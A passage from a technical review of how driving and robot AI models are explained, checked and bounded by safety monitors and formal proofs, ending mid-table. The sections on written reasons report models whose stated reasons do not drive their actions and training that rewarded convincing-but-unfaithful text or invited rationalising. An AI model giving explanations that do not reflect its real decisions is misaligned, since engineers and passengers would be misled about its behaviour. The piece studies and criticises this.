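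Grant and colleagues conclude that most of these models rely on the instruction only when the scene leaves the goal unclear, but π0.5 also relied on it when the goal was fairly obvious. With an empty instruction, its success fell from 91.0% to 31.6% on tasks where the objects made the goal fairly obvious, and from 92.6% to 5.8% on tasks where the scene gave few clues. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports experiments that copy activations between runs, in the parts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 that produce the movement, to find where changed instructions take effect.

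### Replaying one task inside another

Copying activations comes closer to testing faithfulness because it changes the supposed cause directly. Grant and colleagues recorded a policy's activations during one task, then used them to replace its activations, step by step, in a different scene with a different instruction. With π0.5, the arm followed the movement of the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 trials and completed the new task in only 2.6%. The effect was much weaker in two other models, at 52.1% for SmolVLA and 57.0% for GR00T N1.5.

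Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment with π0.5 on a real arm. When the instruction was to put a soft toy in a bowl and the injected activations had been recorded during block stacking, the arm went for the blocks in 26 of 26 runs. With the two tasks swapped, it went for the toy in 18 of 26. It never did the wrong task in 49 runs without injection, and did so once in 48 runs with random activations of the same size. They then moved the object by 10 to 15 cm. In all 50 runs, the arm reached for the spot where the object had been during the recording, and sometimes closed its hand on nothing.

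They infer that the activations hold coordinates rather than a general idea such as "pick up the toy", and that this is why such models often fail when somebody moves an object slightly. The first claim is well supported for the layers they overwrote. But those were layers 16 and 17 of an 18-layer component, close to the output, where the network has probably worked out most of the movement, so overwriting them is close to replaying the recorded commands. Without injection, the same policy reached for the moved object in its new position, so the whole network can use what the camera shows.

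Learned policies lack a written goal, but another result partly recovers one. After removing the instruction, Grant and colleagues could restore the choice of goal in four of the five models by editing the activations at the positions where the instruction would have been. Random edits and edits taken from another task did not restore it. An engineer can therefore find something in these networks that functions as a goal, although this takes experiments.

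To identify more concepts, researchers use sparse autoencoders, additional networks that rewrite activations as a short list of active "features" chosen from thousands. People then name each feature by checking when it is active. Grant and colleagues trained more than 520 of these networks and found features for 79 concepts of motion, objects and space. Their checks show that such a description can easily leave out information the robot needs. In one version, they averaged activations over the 50 positions in which π0.5 holds its next movements. The rewritten activations still captured more than 95% of the variation in the originals, but when the robot ran on them, its success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. Averaging had removed the information about whether the arm was approaching, grasping or finishing.

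The results of removing features one at a time were also hard to interpret. Depending on the model, 28% to 92% of removals had no effect on the task, probably because several features represent the same concept. But in most layers of π0.5's movement component, at least 40% of removals lowered the success rate by 50 percentage points or more. If removing a feature labeled "grasp" makes the robot fail at everything, that is little evidence that the feature represents grasping specifically.

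### The Concept-Wrapper Network

All these methods look for nameable concepts in a network that has finished training. The Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) instead changes the network so that it must use named concepts to make decisions. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the driverless-car company Motional, presented it in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, published in Nature on 2 September 2026. They applied it to a planner that had learned by imitating 80 hours of expert human driving.

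The planner receives a description of the surroundings from the perception module. A generator then proposes 146 candidate paths, 143 from a hand-written rule and three from a network that forecasts traffic. An encoder combines each path with the scene into a list of numbers, z. In the original planner, a final reward layer, R, turns z into a score, which is higher the more the path resembles what a human driver would do. The car follows the path with the highest score.

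Kenny and colleagues removed R and put two new parts in its place. A classifier C turns z into scores for eight or ten concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist", and a new reward layer R′ sees only those scores:

z → C → concept scores → R′ → reward.

Kenny and colleagues froze the rest of the planner and trained the new parts both to match labels describing each driving scene and to choose the same path as the original planner. In simulation, the modified planner's driving measures differed from the original's by less than 1%. Because R′ has no other source of information, the scores must contain whatever decided between the candidates. Kenny and colleagues therefore call the scores a "causally faithful" explanation.

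An example with invented numbers shows what the design offers. The car is beside a traffic cone and has two candidate paths.

| Candidate | "Approaching stopped vehicle" | "Stop" | Reward from R′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Stop | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.9 |

The dashboard shows the scores for the chosen path, so the driver reads "approaching stopped vehicle, 82%". That score is nearly the same for both paths, so it cannot explain the choice on its own. It may still have caused the choice if R′ ranks paths that stop higher when the score is high. An engineer could test this by setting the score to 0.1 for both paths and running R′ again. If the path that drives on now ranks higher, the high score was a cause of the original choice. The original planner has no labelled score that an engineer could change in this way.

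### Three stops on a test track

Kenny and colleagues installed CW-Net in a real car on a private track, with a safety driver at the wheel and the concept scores on the dashboard. They observed how the driver interpreted unstaged surprises.

| What the car did | Driver's first explanation | What the dashboard showed | What the follow-up found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept stopping before a pickup and drop-off zone | The zone | High score for "close to another vehicle" | The driver moved the car away from some parked vehicles, the score fell and the car drove on |
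| Kept stopping beside a traffic cone | The cone | A peak in "approaching stopped vehicle", with no vehicle there | With the cone gone, the car stopped in the same place with a similar peak |
| Stopped for a cyclist | The planner had responded to the cyclist | "Close to cyclist" below 1% | The planner had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist, and a backup system had braked |

In each case the display helped the driver understand the car better. In the cyclist test, the perception module had detected the cyclist, but nobody had configured the planner to receive cyclists as input. A screen that showed only detected objects would have reassured the driver. The concept score suggested that something was wrong, and the driver began to engage self-driving at lower speeds before anyone knew the cause.

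The tests are weaker evidence of causal faithfulness than they appear, though, because the concept scores could have caused the stop in only one of the three, the test with the cone. For the parked vehicles, Kenny and colleagues used an alternative design in which the classifier runs beside the original reward layer and has no influence on it, so its score could predict the stops but not cause them. For the cyclist, the backup system caused the stops.

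In Motional's own account, *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Tomov (2026) claims that if the car brakes, "it's because a given concept triggered it". The cyclist test contradicts this, and so does a fourth stop. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) set that stop aside in the first preprint of the paper because the path generator had caused it, not the "approaching stopped vehicle" concept. The scores can explain only the choice among the 146 candidates. If every candidate is bad, the cause of the result is the generator.

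### Replays for a larger audience

The published paper adds two online studies. In the first, nine Motional drivers and engineers and 30 members of the public watched replays of the three events. Before and after seeing the concept scores, they chose between two possible reasons for the car's behaviour and predicted what it would do if something were different. Eight of the nine and 27 of the 30 improved, which could mean that they switched to the right reason or just became surer of it. People whose understanding improved also tended to predict better. But the study had no comparison group. Its replays also showed only events in which the concept scores had pointed to the right reason, so it can't show whether people would notice a misleading score.

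The second study used recordings from public roads in Las Vegas and had a comparison group. Of the 99 people whose answers were included, 51 saw concept scores and 48 saw the car's speed and steering. After each clip, they answered questions about what the car had detected, why it was acting as it did and what it would do if something changed. For surprising events, the group with concept scores did better by 1.29 standard deviations on the first kind of question, 1.00 on the second and 0.61 on the third. Part of the first gain comes from the display itself, since naming a stopped vehicle makes it easier to answer a question about the car's inputs. The gain in prediction, which is more useful to a driver, was the smallest.

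For ordinary events, Kenny and colleagues report no significant effect after correcting for the number of comparisons, but the group with concept scores was about half a standard deviation worse at saying why the car acted as it did. If the scores made no difference, a gap that large between groups of this size would arise by chance only about once in 80 studies. The result is weak support for the claim that the explanations had no downside in normal driving, though it doesn't establish harm.

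For safety reasons, a human drove the car in Las Vegas while CW-Net ran in the background. Kenny and colleagues selected clips in which the human's driving resembled the planner's odd behaviour on the track. The study shows that people can make good use of such labels, but it does not test whether the labels are faithful, because the scores in those clips had no influence on the car.

The preprint describes a different experiment, which is not in the Nature paper. The experiment had 120 participants, whose agreement with the driver's mistaken belief averaged 3.37 with explanations and 5.46 without.

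### How much the concept scores explain

A concept label can make the car stop even when it describes the road wrongly. Averaged across concepts, the classifier was right only 23% of the time when it reported a concept, although it caught 77% of the real cases. Its average F1 score, which combines these two measures on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.31. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* describes the explanations as accurate, but these figures do not support that. In the preprint, the three concepts in the car tests had F1 scores of 0.17 for "close to another vehicle", 0.33 for "approaching stopped vehicle" and 0.00 for "close to cyclist".

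Kenny and colleagues reply that a concept with poor accuracy is often the most informative, because it exposes something the planner has failed to learn. That is a good answer for an engineer, and the cyclist test supports it. It is less helpful to a passenger, who reads "approaching stopped vehicle", sees an empty road and cannot tell whether the car or the display has gone wrong. The car beside the cone stopped because the planner scored the scene as though a stopped vehicle were ahead, but the label does not explain why the planner still scored it that way after the cone had gone. Explaining that would require interpreting z, which is as hard to interpret as before.

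A harder problem is that the scores may carry information that their labels don't describe. Because the scores are continuous, a difference between 0.80 and 0.82 can give R′ information unrelated to stopped vehicles. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) found such leakage in other networks that base their decisions on concept scores.

There are two reasons to suspect it in CW-Net. First, eight or ten concepts, most of them inaccurate, were enough to reproduce the original planner's driving almost perfectly. Second, the labels describe types of scene. If all 146 candidate paths in a scene had the same labels, a perfect classifier would give them the same scores, and R′ could not choose between them. The choice would then have to depend on differences that the labels do not describe. Kenny and colleagues are right that the scores determine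 the choice, but this doesn't show that the concepts named in the labels do.

Rounding each score to yes or no would prevent most of this leakage, but the planner would probably drive worse. A simpler R′ would also help. The current R′ is a small neural network, so even someone who trusted every label could not easily work out how "close to another vehicle" and "intersection" together led the car to stop.

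The evidence comes from a handful of situations and one planner, an earlier experimental version that Tomov says had "notable gaps". Seven of the nine authors worked at Motional, and the company has not released the planner's weights, so outsiders can't reset a score and rerun a decision. Kenny and colleagues expect the method to work for end-to-end systems and vision-language-action models too, but it would need the original model's training data, with labels for each concept. An unlabeled concept can't appear on the dashboard, though it may still affect the car's decisions through the other scores.

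## Reasons given in words by driving and robot models

The Concept-Wrapper Network can display only the eight or ten concepts its engineers chose in advance. A driving model built on a language model can produce a sentence with each path, such as "nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side". Whether that sentence explains the car's movement depends partly on how the model produced it. The sentence is easy to accept because a human driver might give the same reason.

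### Commentators, reason-first models and side-by-side models

A commentator is a separate model that watches the drive and describes it. Wayve, a British driverless-car company, released one called LINGO-1 in 2023. Wayve trained it on commentary that expert drivers gave as they drove. It answers questions such as "Why did you slow down?" but does not steer the car.

A reason-first model writes its reasoning and then computes an action with that text among its inputs. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes such a driving model from the chip company NVIDIA. A vision-language model takes in camera images and the car's recent motion and writes a "chain of causation", a short text that links a driving decision to its causes. A smaller network, the action expert, then turns random noise into a path for about the next six seconds. Some models that control robot arms work similarly. DeepThinkVLA, for example,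 writes a few sentences about the scene and the next step before each batch of ten small movements.

A side-by-side model learns to produce both its driving and its words from the same internal features. Wayve launched LINGO-2 in April 2024 (Wood, 2024, *Wayve launches multimodal driving model Lingo-2*). According to IoT World Today's *Language Model Enhances Road Navigation, Provides Commentary*, the system feeds camera data and the car's speed and route into one language model, which produces a path and a commentary. Renz, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SimLingo*, also trained a single model to drive and to answer questions. They warned that its answers might not match its behaviour, and added training to align the two.

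The same model can fill more than one of these roles. Alpamayo 2 Super, whose weights NVIDIA released in August 2026, generates reasons for its own paths. NVIDIA also recommends it for labelling recorded drives. For that task, the model by default receives the path the car later took and generates a reason for it, so the reason cannot have influenced the path. The model has 34 billion parameters and is also meant to serve as a teacher for smaller models that run in the car. If engineers use its sentences to explain what a smaller model did, it is serving as a commentator.

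### Why a plausible reason may not be the actual one

In the earlier example, a car stops and the reason shown on its screen is a pedestrian. That reason is correct only if the pedestrian made a difference to the model's decision. The reason is plausible, since there is a pedestrian and a careful driver would stop. Its plausibility is some evidence that the pedestrian made a difference, because cars often stop for pedestrians, but it is weak evidence in the unusual cases where people most want an explanation.

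A commentator can give the wrong reason because it has no access to the decision. If the runtime monitor braked because of a false radar echo, LINGO-1 would still detect the pedestrian and might well give her as the reason. In a side-by-side model, the path may depend on the brake lights of the car ahead while the text mentions the pedestrian. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of driving models that reason, notes that the text in such designs may explain the action only after the fact.

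In a reason-first model, the written reason can affect the path, but the model can also choose a path without relying on it. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), Alpamayo's action expert draws on the images, the car's recent motion and the prompt as well as the written reason. If the images are enough to choose a path, the reason may make no difference.

The training data are another reason for doubt. To label Alpamayo-R1's clips, annotators watched two seconds of video and listed possible causes, then watched the next six seconds to see what the driver did, and wrote a reason. GPT-5 labelled most of the clips in much the same way. Alpamayo-R1 therefore learned to write the reasons an observer would give for a human driver's actions. LINGO-1's drivers at least explained their own actions, but neither model's training text described how a neural network had reached its decision.

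A model's stated reason can be true without influencing the vehicle's path. If a car stops because of a pedestrian, a commentary model that names the pedestrian is right. The usual test of faithfulness, which removes the pedestrian and reruns the decision, would support that explanation. To find out whether the explanation itself affects the decision, researchers also have to edit its wording and check whether the decision changes.

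### Editing the written reason

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, ran both tests. They used 799 scenes from a dataset called DriveLM and 349 from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV. They let each model write its reason, changed the text and had the model compute the path again from the same images. Since a model might react to any change of wording, they subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase:

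effect of an edit = D(path after edit, original path) − D(path after paraphrase, original path),

where D is the average distance between matching points on two paths. If an edit moves the path by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3, the effect is 0.6. For comparison, they also measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras.

| Model | Text deleted | Reason from another scene | Decision negated | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked |
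|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.667 m | 0.112 m | 0.037 m | 0.261 m | 2.58 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.219 m | 0.070 m | 0.101 m | 0.483 m | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.005 m | 0.475 m | 0.600 m | 0.639 m | 3.28 m |
| ORION (on DriveLM) | 0.178 m | 0.022 m | 0.107 m | −0.018 m | 2.41 m |

AutoVLA generates its reasoning text and then its path in one sequence, but removing the text changed the path more than any change to the text's content did. Replacing the text with a row of dots moved the path by 0.440 metres, which was also more than rewriting the decision did. ORION's planner receives a list of numbers instead of the written text, and reversing the decision in the text had no more effect than paraphrasing it.

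In Alpamayo-1.5, by contrast, deleting the reason had about the same effect as paraphrasing it, but contradicting it moved the path by roughly half a metre or more. A likely explanation is that the model can usually choose the path from the images alone, so a reason that agrees with them adds little, while one that disagrees shifts the path.

Manalu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and driving are weakly coupled, because changing the content of the reasoning had at most 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. That is a demanding comparison, since a car without cameras has lost nearly all its information. Rewriting the decision moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's path by 2.1 metres more than paraphrasing it did, which is over half the width of a typical lane.

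A large effect is also not always ideal, because the edited sentences are often false. If the text states that the road is clear while the cameras show a pedestrian, a safe car should ignore the text. A model that followed every edit would be dangerous on the road, even though it would do very well on this test.

The evidence that reasoning text affects a model's actions is stronger for robot arms. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) tested DeepThinkVLA on ten simulated tabletop tasks. The robot succeeded less often when the instruction named the wrong object. Supplying the correct reasoning text recovered 47.8 percentage points of the loss, but success remained 38.0 points below normal. Trinh and colleagues also recount an experiment with the original embodied chain-of-thought policy, a robot model that reasons in text before it acts. Its success on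 the hardest tasks rose from 32% to 80% when people corrected its text.

Trinh and colleagues chose tasks in which the scene alone doesn't reveal the goal, so the robot had to get it from words. The lane, other vehicles and traffic lights determine most of what a car should do, which may be one reason text had less influence in the driving experiments.

### Removing the object that the reason names

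In the other test, Manalu and colleagues used an image editor to erase the object a model had cited, such as a stopped truck, along with its shadow and reflections. They prepared 425 cases for AutoVLA and the two Alpamayo models. The models' new reasons no longer mentioned the erased object, which is good evidence that the reasons depend on what the cameras show.

The paths did not always change to match the written reasons. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right. The path stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

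AutoVLA's unedited reasons matched its paths more often than those of two Alpamayo models did. In DriveLM scenes where AutoVLA's reason included going left or right, the path ended on that side in 187 of 202. The figures were 71 of 155 for Alpamayo-1.5 and 59 of 121 for Alpamayo-R1, both close to the 50% expected by chance.

AutoVLA had the best agreement between words and path, although changing the content of the words had little effect on the path. The two can agree because both can follow from the driving instruction that AutoVLA receives as input, such as an instruction to turn left. Agreement alone is therefore poor evidence that the words influenced the decision.

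The low figures for the Alpamayo models may exaggerate their inconsistency. The measure uses only the path's endpoint, so a car that nudges right around a truck and then follows a bend to the left would count as inconsistent. AutoVLA's "left" and "right" paths typically ended about 7 metres apart, so many were probably turns at junctions, where this problem hardly arises.

### Rewarding agreement between words and path

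NVIDIA's researchers had also noticed such contradictions. After training a small version of Alpamayo-R1 to imitate recorded drives and their labels, they trained it further with reinforcement learning, using several kinds of reward. An AI grader scored each reason from 0 to 5 by comparing it with a reference. To check that the reason matched the path, a program translated the path into simple manoeuvres, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and compared them with the behaviour described in the text.

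| Training | Score for the reason | Agreement with the path | Average path error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m |
| Reward for good reasons | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m |
| Rewards for good reasons and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m |
| Rewards for good reasons, agreement and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m |

When training rewarded only the quality of the reasons, the text became more convincing to the grader but a worse guide to what the car would do. Critics of written explanations worry about this outcome.

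Adding a reward for agreement reversed the decline, but a model can earn this reward by rationalising, that is, by changing its sentence to suit a path it would have chosen anyway. The fall in path error suggests that the driving changed too. According to Manalu and colleagues, the released version of Alpamayo-R1 was trained without reinforcement learning, so its poor result on left and right does not show whether these rewards work. Alpamayo-1.5 was trained with reinforcement learning and did no better on that measure.

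Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, argue that developers should check every step of the reasoning as well as its match with the path. In their driving model, the steps are

scene → description → justification → manoeuvre → path.

In a fully faithful model, each step would depend only on the one before it, so the path could use nothing from the images that the text had left out. Such a model would also be consistent at every step. But Foutter and colleagues point out that consistency does not guarantee faithfulness, because a model can write a perfectly consistent chain of reasoning and compute its path in some other way.

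The researchers trained a critic, Pinocchio, to judge the links and used its judgements as a reward. On about 20,000 driving scenes in Germany, 61.4% of outputs were then consistent throughout, compared with 43.4% for a model rewarded only for accurate paths and 27.7% before reinforcement learning. The path error was about 4% higher than with the accuracy reward alone. Another AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, labelled the critic's training examples and also judged these results, so some of the gain may reflect how Gemini judges.

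Foutter and colleagues also inserted hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. Their model gave both a suitable reason and a matching path in 7.6% of the scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. The 1.6-fold improvement they report amounts to about five scenes against three. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would yield to a cyclist, then steered without slowing down. None of the models had been trained on AI-generated images, which may have made the test harder than a real hazard would be.

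### Better driving and easier debugging

Developers have reasons to add text even if it doesn't faithfully explain the model's decisions. NVIDIA (2026) presents Alpamayo as a way to handle rare driving situations, for which few training recordings exist. Having Alpamayo-R1 write out causes reduced its path error in difficult scenes from 0.994 to 0.868 metres, measured on the best of six predicted paths. A version that wrote only the names of manoeuvres, without reasons, achieved about half of that gain.

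In 75 difficult simulated scenarios, the full model left the drivable area in 11% of runs, compared with 17% for a version that produced only paths. The average distance between incidents that were the car's fault barely changed, from 0.86 to 0.87 kilometres, with wide margins of error.

Better driving also doesn't show that the written reasons are the real reasons for the model's actions. *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (2025) reports that robots trained on written reasoning can keep the benefits even if they skip the writing when they act, so much of the benefit must come from what the network learned from the text. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) adds that reasoning helps when it is reliable and relevant to the action, and that making it longer or denser is not enough.

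NVIDIA also argues that seeing the path and the reason together helps engineers work out whether a fault began in perception, reasoning or the choice of path. This can work even when the reason is not faithful. In one example from *Alpamayo-R1*, the text was an instruction to accelerate after a stop sign, but the path ended halfway. An engineer who saw this would know to examine how the model turns text into a path. The method is less helpful when the sentence and the path agree and both are wrong, because the sentence may mislead the engineer about where the fault began.

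High scores for reasoning do not remove that risk. On NVIDIA's own reasoning benchmark, Alpamayo 2 Super scored 0.433 and GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, scored 0.502. The benchmark compares answers with reference labels, so a model can do well on it without choosing a path. LINGO-2 had a similar weakness. MSPoweruser's *Wayve's new autonomous AI LINGO-2 can interact with passengers and take orders* reported that Wayve had acknowledged that the accuracy of the model's explanations needed more work.

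### Time to write and time to read

Alpamayo-R1 took 99 milliseconds to produce a reason and a path on the graphics processor NVIDIA used for its timing tests, compared with 29 milliseconds for a path alone. It spent the extra 70 milliseconds writing 40 tokens (words or parts of words). A car at 50 km/h travels about a metre in that time. NVIDIA gives 100 milliseconds as a typical limit for real-time driving, so a longer text would have exceeded it. At the same rate per token, writing 200 tokens would take 350 milliseconds, during which the car would travel nearly 5 metres.

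Commentators and side-by-side models can avoid this delay because they can produce the path before finishing the sentence, but the sentence then cannot influence the path. Reason-first models that skip writing out their reasons are also fast, but they produce no text for people to read.

People read reasons much more slowly than any of these models writes them. At an ordinary reading speed of about four words a second, the eleven-word sentence about the stopped truck takes nearly three seconds to read. In that time, a car at 50 km/h travels almost 40 metres, and Alpamayo-R1 could write more than 25 further reasons. An engineer can read them all after the drive, but a passenger can see only a few, so somebody has to decide which ones the screen shows.

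## Proofs and safety limits in place of explanations

A passenger who can't tell whether the car's on-screen explanation is true may settle instead for an assurance that the car will not hit anyone, whatever its reasons for acting. Engineers can sometimes give that assurance even when nobody can explain the system's decisions.

Engineers can have a guarantee about a system without an explanation of its acts, and vice versa. A guarantee is a statement about everything the system can do under stated assumptions, such as "if the radar is accurate to 10 cm and the brakes deliver at least 4 m/s², this car will not run into a stationary object". That statement covers every trip the car makes. An explanation gives a reason for one act, such as "the car stopped because the radar reported an object 5 metres ahead".

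A guarantee makes an explanation unnecessary when the person asking only wants to rule something out. A certifier who asks whether a robot arm can ever exceed a certain speed near a person learns more from a proof than from explanations of a thousand movements. That proof doesn't help someone who asks why the arm picked up the wrong part. People also need an explanation after an accident that the guarantee ruled out, because if the proof was sound, at least one of its assumptions must have been false, and someone has to find out which.

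### A simple component that overrides a complex one

Engineers can rarely prove much about a planner with billions of weights, so they often prove properties of a smaller component instead. In the Simplex design, a complex component generates each command and a simple runtime monitor checks it. If the command could put the machine in a state from which a basic safety controller could not recover it, the monitor discards the command and the safety controller takes over.

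Suppose a delivery robot drives at 1.5 m/s and can brake at 1 m/s², so it needs 1.125 metres to stop. Its monitor runs ten times a second, and the robot covers 0.15 metres between checks. With an obstacle 1.30 metres ahead, the monitor lets the planner continue, because the robot will still have 1.15 metres at the next check. At 1.15 metres the monitor applies the brakes, because waiting for another check would leave only 1.00 metre. The robot stops 2.5 cm short of the obstacle.

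The proof that the robot will stop in time depends on the monitor, the brakes and the distance sensor. It holds whether the planner is a search algorithm, a language model or a random number generator, as long as the planner cannot speed the robot up between checks. The monitor's record gives the full reason for the braking but no information about why the planner was driving toward the obstacle.

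A control barrier limits the planner more gradually. Engineers choose a function h that measures how far the machine is from an unsafe state, with h = 0 at the edge of safety. Every command must then satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α × h,

where α is a positive constant. In plain words, the safety margin may shrink only at a rate proportional to what is left of it, and once it reaches zero it may not shrink at all.

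Suppose a warehouse robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from people, so h is its distance from a person minus 0.5 metres. If α is 1 per second, the robot may approach someone standing still at up to 1.5 m/s from two metres away, and at up to 0.5 m/s from one metre away. If the planner outputs a command of 1.2 m/s at one metre, a filter replaces it with the nearest permitted command, 0.5 m/s. Like model predictive control, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find this command, but it does not predict the next few seconds.

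The condition is harder to meet when the person moves too. If she walks towards the robot at 1 m/s, the robot has to back away at 0.5 m/s when she is one metre away. If a wall stops it from backing away, no command satisfies the condition and the guarantee fails. Engineers therefore have to show that a permitted command always exists. The function h must also allow for the robot's inertia, which this example ignores.

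Finding a suitable function by hand is difficult, so some researchers train a neural network to serve as this kind of safety certificate. They then have to prove that the network works throughout a range of states. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on an annual contest between programs that attempt such proofs. Three programs settled all 12 questions about learned certificates, finding that six certificates held throughout the range and six failed somewhere in it.

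### The following distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed rules that a monitor for road vehicles could enforce. They worked at Mobileye, a company that develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is a mathematical interpretation of the legal duty to take reasonable care. It is meant to ensure that a car never causes an accident. It doesn't guarantee that the car will never be in one, because a car boxed in on a motorway can't stop its neighbours from hitting it.

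The simplest rule concerns following another car. In the worst case that RSS considers, the front car suddenly brakes as hard as the model assumes possible. The rear car accelerates throughout its response time and then brakes only as hard as the model requires. The minimum safe distance is

d = v_r × ρ + ½ × a_accel × ρ² + (v_r + ρ × a_accel)² / (2 × b_min) − v_f² / (2 × b_max),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time and a_accel is the rear car's greatest acceleration during it. The rear car's gentlest braking is b_min, and the front car's hardest is b_max. Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a_accel = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s².

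| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car during the response time, at its present speed | 20 × 0.5 | 10.000 |
| Extra distance from accelerating in that time | ½ × 2 × 0.5² | 0.250 |
| Rear car braking from 21 m/s | 21² / 8 | 55.125 |
| Minus the front car's braking distance | 20² / 16 | −25.000 |
| Minimum safe distance | | 40.375 |

If the gap falls below about 40.4 metres, the rear car must respond within half a second and then brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car which always does this will never hit the car in front. The car starts in a safe situation, and each time the gap becomes unsafe, the required response prevents a collision until the gap is safe again. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) restates the rule as formal theorems, one for cars driving the same way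 and one for cars driving towards each other.

A breach of the rule gives a clear reason for braking. If the gap was 38 metres, the car braked because that is less than the required 40.4. At 41 metres, the rule would not have required it to brake. The reason stays clear in heavy traffic because the car calculates a separate limit for each other road user and obeys the strictest, so a log can record which vehicle set the limit.

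The rule does not explain anything the car does while the gap is safe. The car may have moved in behind a lorry to take the next exit, to let someone pass or because it misread a sign, and at 41 metres the rule permits the move in every case. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deliberately made RSS independent of how a car chooses its route and manoeuvres. Because a car that stays parked also complies, they require a useful set of rules to allow normal traffic as well.

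### An aircraft table too large to read

Aircraft collision avoidance is an example of how replacing a classical method with a learned one affects explanation and proof. Large airliners carry TCAS, which warns pilots of other aircraft. Its successor, ACAS X, has a version for unmanned aircraft called ACAS Xu. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes an early prototype of ACAS Xu.

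ACAS X starts from an explicit model of an encounter between two aircraft, including the uncertainty in sensor readings. A program works out which advisory best reduces the risk of collision without too many unnecessary alerts. For ACAS Xu, the advisories are "clear of conflict" and a weak (1.5 degrees a second) or strong (3 degrees a second) turn to the left or right. The program stores the results in a table, so the aircraft only has to look up the advisory for its situation.

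Engineers wrote the model and the criteria, but the table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is too much for anyone to read through in search of dangerous entries. If each number occupies four bytes, the table holds about 500 million numbers, and reading one every second would take 16 years. An engineer can still look up one situation and compare the scores of the five advisories, which faithfully explains why the system chose one over another.

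The table's size was also a problem for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained 45 neural networks to reproduce it, one for each combination of the previous advisory and a range of times until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network takes in the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds, and gives each advisory a score, where the lowest is best. Together the networks need less than 3 megabytes, over 600 times less than the table. According to Katz and colleagues, they sometimes outperform the table because they give a continuous result, while the table has separate entries.

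The engineers lost a simple way of checking. A program can go through a table entry by entry, but a network accepts infinitely many inputs. Certifiers had previously relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which cannot rule out a bad advisory between the tested cases.

### Proving properties of the networks

Each network contains 300 units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Once an analyst knows which units are passing a number on, the rest of the calculation is linear and easy to analyse. But each unit can do either, so there are 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, a number with 91 digits.

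A tiny network shows how a program can avoid trying them all. Let

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x),

where x lies between −1 and 2, and suppose an engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 2. The first term is at most 2 and the second at most 1, so a quick estimate gives a limit of 3, which isn't good enough. The program then splits the problem. If x is positive, y equals x and is at most 2. Otherwise y equals −x and is at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the proof is complete, although the program has tested no individual value of x.

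Reluplex searches for an input that would break a stated property. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints that is unrelated to the Simplex design. It splits a unit into separate cases only when it can't make progress otherwise, and Katz and colleagues found that the deepest chains of splits involved far fewer than 300 units. Any input the search finds is a counterexample, and if the search rules out every case, the property holds.

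| Property | Networks checked | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| With a distant and much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
| In similar situations, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
| With an intruder directly ahead, the network never advises "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each | Proved for all |
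| With a nearby intruder approaching from the left, it advises "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| With large vertical separation, it never advises a strong turn | 1 | No answer |
| With large vertical separation after a "weak left", it advises "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again | 1 | False |

Reluplex also proved three other properties, each for one network. The successful proofs of the first property took four and a half days of computing.

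The counterexample in the last row showed that the network's output differed from the original table, and engineers planned to correct this by retraining. The 35 failures of the second property turned out to be acceptable, because the networks were biased towards repeating their previous advisory and might continue a turn even with the intruder far away. People needed an explanation of why the networks behaved that way before they could decide that a failed property was harmless.

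### What newer verifiers can settle

In 2026, three tools settled all 186 of the contest's ACAS Xu questions within the limit of 116 seconds per question. The property held in 139 cases and failed in 47. The best results that Ladner and colleagues report for other tasks show that these tools can also handle much larger networks.

| Network | What the tools tried to prove | Best result |
|---|---|---|
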